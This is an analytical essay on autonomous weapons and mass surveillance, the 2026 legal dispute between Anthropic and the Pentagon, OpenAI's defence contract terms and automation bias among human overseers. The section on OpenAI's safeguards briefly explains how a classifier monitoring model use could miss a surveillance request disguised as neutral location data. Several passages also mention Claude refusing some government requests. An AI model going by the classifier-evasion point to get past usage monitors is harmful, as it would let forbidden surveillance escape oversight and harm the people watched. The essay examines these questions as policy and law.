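The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons are already here and spreading fast. Autonomy could be particularly useful to armed groups, because it could let a group with few trained pilots launch many drones at once. Software is also easier to smuggle than missiles. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots* reports Amnesty's argument that a ban could prevent an arms race that would spread these weapons widely.

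Critics of this argument doubt that a treaty would stop groups that ignore treaties. Islamic State made its own landmines in large numbers in Iraq and Syria, long after most states had banned them. Its successors could fit commercial drones with software that anyone can download. But members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, which no one can now steal or sell. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably do more to limit purpose-built military systems than home-made drones. A rule requiring human supervision would do less than a ban, since a group that got the weapon could ignore the rule.

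Autonomous weapons raise a different problem in policing because the law on lethal force is stricter in peacetime. Soldiers may attack an enemy combatant who poses no immediate danger, but police may generally use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. The ICRC (2026) warns that autonomous weapons designed to target people are likely to violate the police standard if police get them. Human Rights Watch explains that an officer can talk to a man with a knife, hear that he is confused, and wait. Someone facing an armed machine may not know how to behave, and the machine may misclassify fear as aggression. The threat of such weapons could also keep people away from peaceful protests.

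Computer Weekly reports that Israel had already used semi-autonomous drones to fire tear gas at protesters in Gaza when Amnesty joined the campaign. This shows that governments will use drones against crowds, although these were not lethal autonomous weapons. The UN weapons convention applies to armed conflict, so a ban under it might still let police use weapons that soldiers could not.

A government that wants to shoot protesters currently needs people who will do it, and sometimes they refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. An autonomous weapon would not refuse for moral reasons. But many governments have found enough soldiers willing to fire, as China's did around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and a repressive government could also use remotely operated weapons.

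Supervision helps least here because the supervisor works for the government that ordered the shooting. A person who had to approve each shot might refuse, but a handful of loyal operators could replace hundreds of soldiers. In a country with independent courts, a record of each approval might deter abuse or help convict someone afterwards.

### How far supervision answers each argument

The table separates two kinds of oversight. In the first, people set limits before launch and can stop the weapon in time, but it remains autonomous. In the second, a person approves each attack, so neither of the campaigners' bans covers the weapon.

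| Argument | Limits and the ability to stop it | Approval of each attack |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | In part | Fully, if the person understands what they approve |
| Dignity | In part, if the operator considers each target; otherwise not at all | In part, because software may still reduce people to data |
| Moral reasons | In part, through the commander's reasons | Fully, if the person weighs each decision |
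| Easier wars: deliberate | Not at all | Not at all |
| Easier wars: accidental | In part, if there is time | In part, if there is time |
| Spread to armed groups | Not at all | Not at all |
| Use by repressive police | Hardly at all | In part, because the operator can refuse |

Human supervision does the least to answer the arguments that autonomous weapons make war easier and will spread. But those arguments apply almost as strongly to remotely piloted drones, which the campaigners do not propose to ban. Arguments about dignity and morality do count against supervised autonomous weapons, but they apply to weapons that kill tank crews as well as those that hunt soldiers on foot. To justify banning only weapons that hunt soldiers on foot, campaigners need the Red Cross's argument that no commander can judge in advance what a person will be doing when the weapon finds them.

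## The case against mass surveillance even with oversight

Many opponents of mass surveillance would not want the government to build a database of people's records even if judges approved every search, auditors checked the searches afterwards, and the software rarely made a mistake. Some object to the collection itself, others to what a later government could do with the records, and some don't trust one part of the state to police another.

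### What people stop reading and saying

If people know that the government keeps everyone's messages, some will avoid certain subjects, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Oversight can't undo this. If an analyst reads someone's messages without good reason, an auditor may notice and a court can order the agency to delete them, but no review can recover what people never wrote. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) contrasts two accounts of the effect. The older one stresses fear of prosecution. The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove adds fear of leaks, embarrassment or being seen as deviant, and compares surveillance to pollution because it harms society as a whole as well as particular people.

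American judges have often found claims of a chilling effect too vague. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's data-gathering on civilians, ruling that a "subjective 'chill'" could not substitute for a specific harm. Penney looked for objective evidence in Wikipedia traffic before and after Snowden's disclosures of June 2013.

He chose 48 articles that matched a Homeland Security list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in total. Views fell by more than 30% immediately after the disclosures, or by just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which had drawn huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% that month. The general fall therefore leaves roughly 10 percentage points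 unexplained, twice the 5% drop that an earlier study found in Google searches for sensitive terms.

Penney then compared the 30 most sensitive articles with others that should not worry readers. The sensitive articles lost about 26% of their views, while articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and ports, lost 2%. Articles on security agencies lost 19% in one analysis and 7% in another. Neither drop was statistically significant, but either may still have been real, so the true gap between these articles and the sensitive ones may be smaller than it looks.

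The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Views of the sensitive articles went from rising to falling, but only if the analysis excludes the article on Hamas. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the study's method but notes that it counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. Counting only desktop views could explain a slow decline, but is unlikely to explain a sudden drop in June.

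Other evidence from the period is self-reported. In a survey by the writers' organisation PEN America, one in six writers said they had curbed their content, according to The Intercept (2016). Reason describes a study by Elizabeth Stoycheff in which people were less willing to comment online even if they believed government surveillance was necessary and thought most others agreed with them.

#### Newer experiments

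Two experiments published in 2026 tested the effect more directly. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users a notification and a news article every three days for six weeks. Each time, they chose at random whether the material mentioned online tracking. For example, one person might read about new abortion bans in the United States, while another read about women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans.

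After people saw material about tracking, their comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable fell by about 13% for searching for information and about 23% for disclosing personal information. These effects are small and mostly concern how people felt rather than what they did. People who saw more of the material over the six weeks were less comfortable searching than other participants, but not clearly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal information. The study also covered tracking by companies, so it does not isolate the effect of fear of the government.

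*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Reminding participants that the government might see their online activity made them 3.3 percentage points less likely to answer politically sensitive questions. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who did not. A small average effect can therefore hide a larger one among the people who know most about politics. Assuring participants that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference.

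Not every study finds a chilling effect. Festic and colleagues list an experiment in which teaching Austrian students about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour. In Hong Kong, opponents of the government were more afraid of the new national security law, but this fear was associated with more political activity on Facebook. But experiments may miss part of the effect because the control group also lives with surveillance. Penney makes the related argument in Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026) that the sense of being watched shapes "the baseline of how we live".

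The evidence supports a real but usually modest chilling effect, which a government might accept in order to prevent attacks. None of these studies compares surveillance that has good oversight with surveillance that has none. But PRISM, the programme at the centre of Penney's study, already operated under a court's supervision, which evidently did not reassure all of Wikipedia's readers. A secret programme would not frighten anyone until it leaked, but until then voters could not approve or reject it.

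### Harmless records, joined together

People may be content to tell their pharmacist about a prescription, their employer about an absence and a bus company about a journey without agreeing that one official should see all three. The moral objection to joining what Anthropic calls "scattered, individually innocuous data" is that doing so wrongs the person even if keeping each record separately does not.

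The Supreme Court came close to making this argument in United States v. Jones (2012). Police had followed a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Anyone on the street could have seen the car at any moment, but five justices wrote or joined separate opinions suggesting that long-term tracking could still invade the driver's privacy. Justice Samuel Alito observed that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy had been practical. Following someone for a month took a team of officers, so police seldom did it.

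Critics of the argument ask how many records it takes to cause harm. If one day of tracking is harmless and 28 days are not, someone has to say on which day the harm begins. This is a serious difficulty for judges, but less so for the moral claim, because harm can build up gradually without a clear starting point. Legislatures set a legal limit for drinking and driving even though no single drink makes a driver unfit.

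A legislature could keep tax, health and police records in separate systems and require a court's approval to combine them. This would protect people as long as the rules lasted, but all the records would still be there for a government that changed the rules.

### Power that outlasts the promise

In 1910 President William Taft promised Americans that the census would not expose any individual's affairs. In 1942, during the war with Japan, Congress suspended the law that kept census answers confidential, which removed protection from answers people had already given. The Census Bureau gave the Army neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans, which helped it remove them to camps, and in 1943 gave the Secret Service names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

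The case shows why critics distrust limits on how officials use data. A new government can repeal such limits in a day and immediately search years of records, whereas it would have much less to search if its predecessors had never collected them. Critics fear most for political opponents. Karpa describes how autocrats stay in power by using surveillance to identify whom to arrest or buy off and to frighten everyone else into silence. An elected government that inherited the same system could use it to find out who funds a rival party or which reporters meet its critics.

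This argument could also apply to censuses and tax records, which governments need and nobody proposes to abolish because an official might misuse them. Congress also restored the confidentiality of the census after the war. Critics can fairly reply that the risk of misuse is a reason to collect only what a public service needs and to delete it early. But even a government that inherited no database could buy or demand much of the same information from companies, so refusing to build one protects people only partly.

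### Overseers who work for the state

Martin Luther King was a political problem for the officials who were supposed to protect him from unlawful surveillance. In 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy, who was responsible for supervising the FBI, approved its wiretaps on King. The bureau also bugged King's hotel rooms, and in 1964 it sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself.

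The main reply to this objection is that judges and legislators, unlike Kennedy, are outside the executive. In June 2026, in Chatrie v. United States, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that police had conducted a search when they obtained a bank robber's location data from Google. They had used a geofence warrant, which covers phones near a given place at a given time rather than a known suspect's records. According to EFF's *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data* (2026), the decision protects even short-term records of a person's movements. But as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* notes, the majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid.

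Chatrie learned about the search because prosecutors used the results against him. People under secret surveillance usually can't challenge it because they can't show that it affected them. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), five justices dismissed a case against surveillance under Section 702 partly because they found the plaintiffs' fears "too speculative". The surveillance court sees the secret programmes, but it mostly hears from the government's lawyers. Congress also gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board access to classified material, but President Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum.

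Governments have nevertheless ended some programmes after review. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records was unlawful, and Congress stopped it. Supporters of oversight can cite this as a success, though the surveillance court had been approving the collection since 2006 and the public debate began only with Snowden's leak. They have a better example from 2017, when the surveillance court's criticism of repeated violations, rather than a leak, led the National Security Agency to stop collecting messages that merely mentioned a foreign target.

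The objection is therefore a better argument for independent judges, public rulings and a right to sue than for a ban. Judges who issue ordinary warrants also work for the state, and few people conclude from this that police should never search a house.

### Where mass surveillance begins

Defenders also reply that these arguments apply to bulk surveillance, while many AI searches look for particular people. The London police's use of live face recognition shows that the two can be hard to separate, because cameras in busy places compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The police say this has contributed to 2,100 arrests since 2024, including 100 of sex offenders, according to The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*.

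Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy in the High Court. The system had mistaken Thompson for his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

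Carlo calls the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition "mass surveillance" in Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. The police commissioner's barristers describe it in 11KBW's *Anya Proops KC and Raphael Hogarth for successful Met Commissioner* as mainly a way to find people whom police need to locate. Both descriptions are accurate, because Carlo is referring to everyone whose face the software examines and the barristers only to the people it is used to find.

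The judges dismissed the case in April 2026, and the claimants said they would appeal. But the ruling does not settle whether the surveillance counts as mass or targeted. Page explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the court considered whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights. A policy can pass that test under either classification.

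A camera van that checks faces against a police watchlist at a station entrance for one afternoon falls short of mass surveillance, especially if the system immediately deletes faces that don't match. Permanent cameras on every street would be mass surveillance even with the same watchlist and deletion rule, because nobody could go out without being checked. There is no obvious number of cameras at which limited use becomes mass surveillance. It is more useful to ask what happens to people who are not on the watchlist, and whether they can avoid being checked, than to ask whether police have a target.

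### What better accuracy changes

A common objection to autonomous weapons is that they might kill the wrong people. This objection weakens as the weapons become more accurate, but the arguments about dignity and moral reasons remain.

Accuracy helps in surveillance too, since better face matching might have prevented Thompson's encounter with the police. In the earlier example of a nationwide scan, a perfectly accurate system would not flag innocent people for an analyst to review, but the government would still have searched their records. It could also use the same system to find the organisers of a strike or the source of an embarrassing story.

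Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that notices every act of littering or jaywalking and fines the person immediately. The system would do harm by working as intended. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) argues that same-sex relationships became accepted partly because people could have them while they were still illegal. Texas could prosecute men for consensual sex with each other until 2003. Police found the two men whose case ended that law only because someone had falsely reported a gunman in the apartment. An accurate surveillance system could have found thousands of such couples.

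Mass surveillance could also find drunk drivers and violent husbands, so perfect enforcement is most worrying where the law itself is unjust. In war, a more accurate weapon can spare the civilians its critics want to protect, though a government could also use it to assassinate dissidents. Greater accuracy in mass surveillance worsens the loss of privacy that critics object to, because the government learns more about the people it watches.

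## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for two purposes, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Pentagon officials said they had no interest in either use, but they refused to let a supplier forbid either one. The dispute has since reached two federal courts.

### From a $200 million contract to a ban

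American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic supplied a version called Claude Gov, with looser rules than it sets for commercial customers. The Pentagon could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

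While these two limits were in force, the Pentagon did not treat them as a security risk, and it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of which neither side disputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. From December, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memo requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon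 contract for AI services.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who attended, and whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies essential to national defence, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

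Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused to drop the limits. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI had agreed in principle to take Anthropic's place, according to *All Lawful Use*, Astral Codex Ten's commentary on the dispute.

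Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case

The day before the deadline, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. He said it only wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Taken literally, his remark about weapons is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. Parnell may have meant weapons that operate with no human involvement.

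A department that wanted neither use would seem to lose little by promising to avoid both. Hegseth argued that the promise would give a company power over the armed forces. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and wrote that those decisions belonged to the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives".

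Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic's terms restricted the Pentagon more than the law did, that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and that it had become hostile in the press. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it believed the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits.

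The "approval role" came from a meeting in December. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering to relax a ban that would otherwise have applied in full, but having to call would be a serious problem for a commander with only minutes to act. The offer also made the company look more like a participant in military decisions.

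Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. The executive had raised the question with a software vendor, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more careful case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on, because the military then cannot be sure what the system will do. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. It does not explain why Hegseth ordered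 defence contractors to stop even their civilian business with Anthropic.

### Anthropic's two reasons

Amodei objects to mass domestic surveillance in principle, but he objects to fully autonomous weapons only because AI is not yet reliable enough. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making it more reliable, but by his account, officials did not accept.

The difference affects how much weight a supplier's view deserves. Anthropic trains and tests Claude, so it is well placed to say how often the model makes mistakes. A helicopter manufacturer can likewise warn against flying in heavy icing without dictating military strategy. In a January email to Michael, Amodei said his proposals came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and were not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Anthropic has no comparable expertise in how much surveillance a democracy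 should allow. Its view may be right, but voters and legislators have a better claim to decide.

A limit based on reliability is also easier to remove. Amodei's statement sets no test for when a model is reliable enough, so the Pentagon could declare a new model ready while Anthropic insisted it was not. A company that wanted the contract might be tempted to agree too early. The limit is also narrow. It might not cover a swarm of drones supervised by one overworked operator with a stop button, because a human would still be on the loop.

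In private, Anthropic gave both moral and reliability reasons for both limits. Its emails and testimony, as described by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, include the technical worry that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The company also said that giving up its essential limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and it did not exclude the limit on weapons. But it offered to help perfect autonomous weapons, which a company that thought them wrong in themselves would be unlikely to do. Reliability seems to be the deciding reason for the weapons limit, and the moral objection for the surveillance limit.

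That moral objection covers only surveillance of Americans, and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work. This limit makes sense if the main danger is that a government will use what it learns against its own critics and voters. It is harder to defend if assembling a detailed picture of someone's private life is itself wrong, because that objection would apply to foreigners too.

### Two laws, two rulings

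Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts, filing both cases on 9 March. In its brief to the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) stressed that the laws give the government different powers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* shows how much the two laws' definitions of a supply-chain risk differ.

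| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an IT product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
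| Outcome | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Position in November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

#### Judge Lin's ruling

In March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. In August, she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation did not fit § 3252. Congress wrote that law to stop covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly.

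The evidence undercut Michael's warning about interference during an operation. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot change the model, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before deployment. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

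Lin found this hard to believe, given how officials had behaved. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security a few days before he declared Anthropic a threat. The day after the designation, Michael thought a deal was close. The White House later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. The Pentagon's rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating the contract.

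Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had been less receptive from the start, declining in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict.

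Anthropic argued in its opening brief that Hegseth had found no sabotage plot, malicious code or covert ties to a foreign adversary, according to MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026). At the hearing in May, two of the three judges were more interested in the technology. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei had cited much the same weakness as his reason to keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, but the judges treated it as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust the supplier.

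In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Rao joined it. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but held that § 4713 depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which concerned a different law.

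By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those cases. Lin's ruling describes one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

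The courts also described Anthropic's restrictions differently. Lin found that the limits on Pentagon work were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The appeals judges relied on the company's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude. Both descriptions can be true, because training may make a model refuse some requests without reliably enforcing a whole usage policy. But if training a model to refuse requests is enough to create a supply-chain risk, the definition could cover almost every AI company. The majority's defenders can answer that the secretary must also find that the risk is significant, the removal is necessary and milder measures are unavailable.

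Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's complaint that a law aimed at "hostile foreign actors" now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

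On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision on the rehearing, and the two sides had not announced a settlement.

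Meanwhile, defence contractors cannot use Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work, but the appeals court's ruling does not bar other agencies from using them. Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Both accepted that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude, but they disagreed about what further action it could take.

### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI published extracts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February and added new terms on 2 March. The company names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract language is narrower than these red lines in several places.

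| Subject | What the contract allows or forbids | How it relates to existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| General use | Allows "all lawful purposes" | Follows the law, operational requirements, and safety and oversight protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not "independently direct" them where the rules require human control | Depends on law, regulation and Pentagon policy |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The AI may not make those that require a human's approval | Depends on the same rules |
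| Weapons testing | The Pentagon must test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deploying it | Cites the January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 |
| Intelligence | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Follows the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives |
| Law enforcement | No domestic use, with exceptions | Allows whatever the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other laws permit |
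| Domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys | Goes further than current law on purchased data |

The weapons clause may prohibit very little, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. If senior officials had approved a drone that selects its own targets, the Pentagon could argue that the clause did not apply because no policy required human control at that point.

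OpenAI relies more on limiting where its software runs. The agreement covers only models in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model on board, so its models cannot power them. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after jamming cuts its radio link, but less so for a drone that stays connected, or for software in a command centre that picks targets and sends them to a weapon.

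The original surveillance terms mostly restated existing law. The Intercept (2026) reports that they were widely criticized as vague. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the additions after that criticism. The new ban on tracking Americans with purchased personal data is a real gain, because Amodei had cited such purchases as an example of what current law permits. The Pentagon therefore accepted a limit stricter than the law from one supplier within days of punishing another that had insisted on one. OpenAI says officials already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, so the officials may have thought they were conceding nothing.

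The added terms cover "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so an analyst who searched a foreign database full of Americans' messages might not break them. OpenAI says the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, but the contract language the company quotes does not include that assurance.

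OpenAI also says that later changes to law or policy would not loosen the terms, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The extracts specify a dated version only for the weapons directive. The clause on directing autonomous weapons refers only to what "Department policy" requires, and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy.

#### How OpenAI would check

OpenAI can see more of how the Pentagon uses its models than Anthropic could. It runs its own "safety stack", the software and other safeguards around the model, which includes classifiers meant to detect forbidden uses. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

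Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a message to his staff, which The Information reported and Lin's ruling cited. A classifier might well detect a request to follow a named senator, but it would have more trouble with a request to find patterns in a table of phone locations if nothing in the table showed whether the phones were in Ohio or Iraq.

These safeguards are also hard to reconcile with the government's other positions. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and can update it, but President Trump's June memorandum bars companies from keeping the ability to block AI that American forces depend on. The D.C. Circuit's definition of manipulation might cover OpenAI's safeguards too. OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Anthropic's support.

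#### Google and xAI

Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to AFN's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам*, a Russian-language news report. Hegseth's January memo would require an "any lawful use" clause in any new AI contract with either company. In February 2025, Google had dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A year later, more than 100 Google workers asked for limits like Anthropic's on the military's use of Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026).

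### Who should set the limit

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A company can also change its rules for commercial reasons without asking anyone. If every supplier set its own limits, an officer using three models for one operation might have to follow three sets of rules.

But "all lawful purposes" leaves much of the decision to the executive branch rather than to voters or Congress. The Pentagon writes its own rules on autonomous weapons. Agencies also interpret surveillance law for themselves, often in secret, as the Defense Intelligence Agency did when it bought location data without a warrant. A new use of AI may be lawful only because Congress never considered it. The democratic argument therefore supports legislation more than it supports letting the Pentagon do anything not yet forbidden.

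Anthropic's refusal was legitimate in a more limited way. A company can decline to sell a product for a use it considers wrong or unsafe, just as the Pentagon can decline to buy it. This does not give the company a right to set national policy. The refusal also gives the public little lasting protection, since another supplier was ready to replace Anthropic the same day.

A promise of human oversight adds something to the law only if it is stricter than the law and someone outside the Pentagon can discover a breach. Parnell's assurance meets neither condition, because a spokesman's statement does not bind the current secretary or the next one. Anthropic's limits were stricter than the law, but the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI can see more, and at least one of its terms goes beyond the law. Its remedy for a breach is to end the contract, which it may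 hesitate to do after seeing how the government treated Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits.

If the Pentagon, looking for foreign agents, bought location records for every phone near a series of protests, "all lawful purposes" terms would probably allow it to analyse them with an AI model. Anthropic's limit might forbid this as mass surveillance, but the company would be unlikely to find out. Under OpenAI's terms, officials could say they were tracking foreigners and had not deliberately monitored the Americans in the crowd. The protesters would have no say in how either company and the Pentagon settled the question, whereas a statute could define the forbidden use and let the protesters sue.

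## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

A human overseer prevents harm only by noticing when an AI system is wrong and acting on it. People often fail to do this, though how often depends on the task, their training and what they can see for themselves. Researchers know the right answer in experiments, but nobody is in danger, and when the danger is real, outsiders seldom learn how many mistakes the overseers caught.

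### How automation bias works

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Operators make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, for example by firing at a friendly aircraft that the system has labelled hostile. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no warning. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish both from "algorithm aversion", in which people reject a machine's advice that is more reliable than their own judgment. The crew of the USS Vincennes did this when they disbelieved their ship's correct data about an airliner.

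A good record makes automation bias more likely. If a system has been right 500 times in a row, carefully checking the next answer feels like wasted effort. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors from automation bias with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators also get less practice at doing the task themselves. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation", because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails.

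In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) see the same problem among people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human input. The agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Time pressure adds to the problem because people without time to form their own view have little choice but to accept the machine's result. Missing information has the same effect even without a deadline. An analyst who sees only a name and a score of 87%, without the messages behind it, can't tell that the software confused two cousins. Failing to catch that error is not really a bias, and making the analyst more alert would not help.

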